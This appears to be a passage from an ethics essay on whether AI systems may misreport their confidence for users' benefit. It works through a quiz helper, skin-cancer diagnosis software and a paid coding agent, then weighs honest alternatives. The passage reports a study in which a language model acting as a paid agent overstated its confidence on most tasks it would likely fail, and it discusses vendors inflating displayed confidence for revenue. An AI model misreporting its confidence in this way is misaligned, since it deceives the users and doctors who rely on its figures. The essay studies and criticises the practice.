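| Outside approval | Hardly needed | Possible, but hard to earn | Fails |

Since the burden of proof is on the deceiver, an "unproven" counts against the deception until someone produces the evidence.

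### The quiz helper

The benefit to players is small. In a simulation by Vodrahalli and colleagues, inflated confidence raised people's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points when the advice was right 85% of the time, and by 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. A player might therefore get three more questions right in every hundred. But quiz apps usually reveal the answer after each question, and people who get that kind of feedback learn to discount an overconfident AI within about 50 rounds, so the gain may not last beyond the first few evenings. Players who want to test their own memory may not consider it a gain.

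The app could easily get consent by offering a "pushy helper" setting and explaining that it exaggerates. Pacific Standard suggests that people can forgive a workout program that deceives them, since its designer is plainly on their side and they can change the settings if they dislike the lies. A player who turned on the pushy helper would be much like someone who sets their watch five minutes fast.

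The developer could also defend the practice in public without much embarrassment, because most players probably wouldn't mind. But making it public could remove the benefit. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, people who knew that an AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct advice.

The helper can harm others in a league with a prize, because a player who wins because of it takes the prize from somebody else. Otherwise, the worst result is probably that a player gets used to seeing 90% beside answers that deserve 75%, and reads other AI systems' figures the same way.

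The quiz helper seems permissible with the setting. Without it, the helper does little harm, but the developer has no good reason for the secrecy.

### The doctor and the patient

Definitions of benevolent deception usually assume that the person deceived benefits. In the hospital, the doctor is deceived mainly for the patient's sake. The doctor may make fewer mistakes as a result, but she also has to sign the diagnosis and answer for it.

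Suppose the software calculates that a mole is 70% likely to be harmless. With the Stanford formula at α = 1 and β = 1, the screen would show 86%. A doctor who removes any mole with more than a 20% chance of being cancerous should remove this one, because the calculated chance is 30%. But she would leave it, because the displayed figure implies a chance of only 14%.

The error can also spread to other decisions. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi discusses epistemic paternalism, or interfering with people's inquiries without their consent in order to improve their beliefs. Joshi objects that what someone should believe depends on all their evidence, and pieces of evidence can interact in complicated ways. A paternalist therefore has to be in an unusually strong position to know what the interference will do.

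Suppose the doctor orders a second test, and its result triples the odds of cancer. The chance of cancer rises from the true figure of 30% to 56%, but a doctor starting from the displayed figure of 14% would put it at only 32%. If the hospital treats anything above 50% as urgent, this patient joins the ordinary waiting list, although the doctor has interpreted the second test correctly. The software's maker may have chosen the inflation to improve the first decision, and probably knows nothing about the later one.

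The doctor could agree to a display that exaggerates the AI's confidence, but it is less clear whether she can agree for her patients. Patients don't normally approve the settings of hospital equipment, and few would want to. But they trust the doctor to understand her instruments, which she doesn't if the figure is secretly inflated. If a patient asks how sure she is that the mole is harmless, she may answer "about 86%" in good faith, and the patient may use that false figure to decide whether to ask for a second opinion.

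Average gains also mean something different in a hospital, where the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the inflated figures lead to 20 more right diagnoses and 8 more wrong ones. A quiz player with the same results would be 12 points better off, but the benefit to the 20 patients doesn't make up for an untreated cancer in one of the 8.

Stanford HAI reports Zou's reply that such errors are inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. Even a perfectly calibrated AI can't prevent bad outcomes if its advice is so vague that people ignore it. This point is serious because keeping the accurate display would leave 20 people with wrong diagnoses, and they matter as much as the other 8. Medicine also accepts trades of this kind, as in cancer screening, which saves some lives and puts other people through biopsies they didn't need.

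But a screening programme can tell people about the risk and let them decline. The eight patients were not given that choice, and they would find it hard to discover what went wrong, since the record shows that a doctor followed a confident recommendation. Zou also compares inflated figures only with accurate figures that doctors ignore. The hospital would need to compare the inflated figures with the best honest display it could find.

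The losses may fall repeatedly on the same kinds of patient. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula raises low confidence figures most. If software trained mainly on photographs of pale skin gave lower confidence figures for dark skin, the formula would exaggerate most for the patients for whom the software was least reliable. An overall accuracy figure could hide this completely. The formula is also not adapted to individual users, so a tired junior doctor who already follows the software too readily would get the same push as a stubborn consultant.

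Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that developers could fit the formula differently where mistakes are very harmful. A developer could, for example, count a missed cancer as much worse than a needless biopsy. That would probably make the display safer, but the doctor would still take the result for a probability and combine it with her other tests.

In principle, a regulator could approve a display that misreports an AI's confidence if a trial showed that it worked better than honest displays for every important group of patients, and if the hospital kept the true figures on record. The Stanford experiments fall well short of that standard because none of them involved clinicians.

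### A vendor that gains from use

The coding agent's maker could claim to meet Adar and colleagues' definition of benevolent deception, since it intends to help its customers as well as itself. But the amount of exaggeration that earns the company the most money is unlikely to be the amount that helps its customers most.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this conflict mathematically. A user can do a task herself at a cost of e, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee, c, to attempt it. Success is worth r. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is greater than

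1 − (e − c) / r.

If a new feature is worth $100 to an engineer, building it herself would cost $40 and an agent charges $10, she gains by delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. An agent with a 40% chance earns nothing if it reports this truthfully and she keeps the task. If it reports high confidence and she believes it, it earns $10 even if it fails.

Concern for its reputation is not enough to keep the agent honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game, so an agent interested in revenue would have no reason to stick to it. If the engineer assumed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, and a bluff would not damage the agent's reputation for honesty. An agent that cares enough about immediate income does best by exaggerating.

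The researchers then had a large language model play the agent and told it the true chance of success. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who fully understood the agent's incentives could not recover it. If every agent were highly capable, users would still lose 36% of the gains.

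This model describes a company that pursues revenue. A conscientious company might stop exaggerating once customers stopped benefiting, but it would have to give up income, and customers could not easily tell whether it had stopped. Danaher compares robots' signals to the letters in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, which Cyrano writes and a younger man signs, so that the woman who receives them falls in love with someone who doesn't exist. People who receive a robot's signals should likewise ask whose motives they serve. An engineer who sees "92% confident" beside a task will probably take it for the agent's own estimate, even though the number partly reflects the company's sales target.

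Danaher also points out that some professionals, such as lawyers, owe their clients special duties of loyalty, and suggests that robots or the companies behind them might take on similar duties. A company whose software advises people on whether to buy more of its services would break such a duty if it inflated that advice.

The company could not defend its practice in public either. A notice saying "We exaggerate our agent's confidence so that you will buy more tasks" would drive customers away, and adding that the company means well would not help much. Harm to others depends on what the code does. A broken colour scheme on an internal web page hurts nobody, but a faulty payment system could charge thousands of shoppers twice.

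### Comfort, effort and evidence

The familiar examples of benevolent deception support misreporting an AI's confidence less than they seem to. A progress bar that speeds up near the end makes a wait more pleasant, and the user usually has nothing to decide. A rehabilitation robot that under-reports a patient's effort makes the patient push harder. People use a confidence figure, however, as evidence when deciding what to believe and do.

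A clinic can separate the useful effect of a false effort reading from the patient's decisions. The patient exercises with the distorted bar, and the therapist measures progress in sessions with accurate readings. An AI's displayed confidence can't be separated from decisions in this way, because its only purpose is to influence them.

A defender of altered confidence can use the same point to argue that if the figure exists to improve decisions, it should be judged by whether it does. By that measure, an inflated 80% that leads people to the right answer is better than an accurate 70% that they ignore. The benefit can also outlast the false belief. A patient keeps a correct diagnosis after the doctor learns that the figure was too high, just as a stroke patient keeps a stronger hand after learning about the screen. In that respect, false confidence is easier to defend than a companion robot's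 pretended love.

This is the best argument for altering the number, but it doesn't justify presenting the result as a probability. On a windy day, a weather forecast may give the temperature as 2 degrees and add that it "feels like −4". The second number helps people choose a coat, and because it is labeled, it doesn't deceive them. An AI could similarly turn the Stanford formula's output into "advice strength: 4 out of 5", with the true probability available beside it.

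An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same altered numbers, labelled for one group as the AI's chance of being right and for the other as the strength of its advice. If both groups decided equally well, the false label would be unnecessary. If the group with the honest label did much worse, the benefit would depend on people's mistaken belief about how often the AI is right. The defender would then have to justify the deception itself, and could no longer describe it as a better way of presenting information.

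Other deceptions are more like misreported AI confidence because people act on them. Vice asks whether a government might make cars overstate their speed so that drivers slow down. A speedometer that reads too high usually errs on the side of safety. An inflated confidence figure doesn't, because it makes a wrong "harmless" as convincing as a right one, and does the same for a wrong "cancerous", which could lead to unnecessary surgery.

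Liu and colleagues describe a self-driving car that may signal that it will go first and then deliberately give way, which in some cases could make a junction safer. Like the doctor, the other driver acts on false information, but the car controls its own brakes and can prevent the false signal from causing a crash. Diagnostic software can't prevent the harm if its misreported confidence leads a doctor to leave a dangerous mole untreated.

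### Danaher's types and public opinion

A false confidence figure can belong to more than one of Danaher's types of deception. A doctor who sees "harmless, 86%" will probably read it as a fact about the mole, which makes it external-state deception. If she reads it as a report of the AI's certainty, it is superficial-state deception, because the software signals more certainty than it has. The false figure also conceals the true, lower one, but calling this hidden-state deception adds little, since any false number does the same.

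The external-state reading seems the most important, because the doctor has to treat the mole, not the software. Danaher would apply the same rules here to robots and people. A pathologist who was 70% sure of a result but told a surgeon "86%", because surgeons tend not to listen, would be misleading a colleague about a patient. Most hospitals would tell the pathologist to argue the case more forcefully without changing the number.

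Danaher's defence of superficial-state deception doesn't do much to justify misreported confidence either, because it covers only behaviour that is complete and consistent. An AI that displays 86% confidence but is right 70% of the time is not consistent. Its developers can also read the original confidence figure, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour.

The type of deception alone is a poor guide to public reactions. In Rosero and colleagues' survey, people on average mildly approved of the external-state deception, which was a lie to comfort a widow with Alzheimer's disease. She could do little with the truth, whereas a doctor needs it to choose a treatment. Melo Cruz and colleagues' scenario, where an instructor falsely encourages someone sorting pills, is a closer match because a mistake could injure someone. At most about a quarter of the answers accepted deception there. The comparison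 is still imperfect because the lie would not have made the learner more accurate.

Users complain about overconfident AI. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies expressing more certainty than is warranted as a violation of social norms, alongside flattery and excessive agreement, and counts 237 examples of it in its collection of complaints. One user, in the study's paraphrase, considered a confidently wrong answer "worse than no answer at all". But people complain when they notice a mistake. People nudged towards a right answer by an inflated confidence figure would have nothing to report, so the complaints can't show how people would judge the practice if they knew both its benefits and its harms.

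A useful survey would describe the 20 patients who gain and the 8 who lose, and ask some people to imagine being the doctor and others the patient. It would also mention the honest alternatives, because people may accept a deception when they think the only other choice is a worse diagnosis.

### Honest ways to make people listen

If people ignore good advice, a developer can try to find out why. A bare percentage may be a poor way to persuade them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and that the effect of an explanation depended substantially on its quality. A quiz helper that recommends "1890s" for a painting could point out the electric street lamp in the corner, which the player can check, unlike a percentage.

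Explanations can mislead too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a finding that longer, more elaborate explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations worked better when they showed where and why the AI might fail. For the mole software, a note that the photograph is blurred at the lower edge may be more useful than a fluent paragraph about skin cancer.

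Sometimes the problem is the user's opinion of their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. An app could tell a player, truthfully, "You get about half of these right. The helper gets 85%." This corrects the player's mistaken comparison without changing the AI's reported confidence. Some players will find it rude, but it gives them a reason to listen that will still hold after they see the answers.

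However, trying to change people's self-confidence is not always honest. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict share prices from short summaries of company meetings, then showed them an AI's prediction. When the predictions differed, very confident participants adopted the AI's 23% of the time, compared with 42% for less confident ones. The researchers suggest that software could adjust people's confidence by wording the summaries more positively or negatively without changing the facts.

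They avoided changing the facts because that could damage objectivity and trust. But an investor who doesn't know that software chose the tone to make them doubt themselves could reasonably feel manipulated, even if every sentence is true. Less confident people accepted the AI's advice more often both when it was right (41% against 28%) and when it was wrong (43% against 21%). Making everyone doubt themselves would therefore increase their reliance on bad advice as well as good, much as inflating the AI's confidence does.

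A developer could also hide the confidence figure, as a personal trainer covers a treadmill's display. This avoids showing a false number, but Li and colleagues point out that it gives up the benefits of showing uncertainty. It might suit the quiz better than the hospital, where a doctor needs to know which results to check again.

For the hospital, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's method of aligning the AI's confidence with the doctor's own is more promising, though its measured gains have been modest so far. The coding company could take the simpler step of refunding customers when a task fails, which would make exaggeration less profitable. The agent could still gain by exaggerating, since a 40% chance of a $10 fee is better than no fee. The company would therefore also need to publish how often tasks succeed at each level of displayed confidence.
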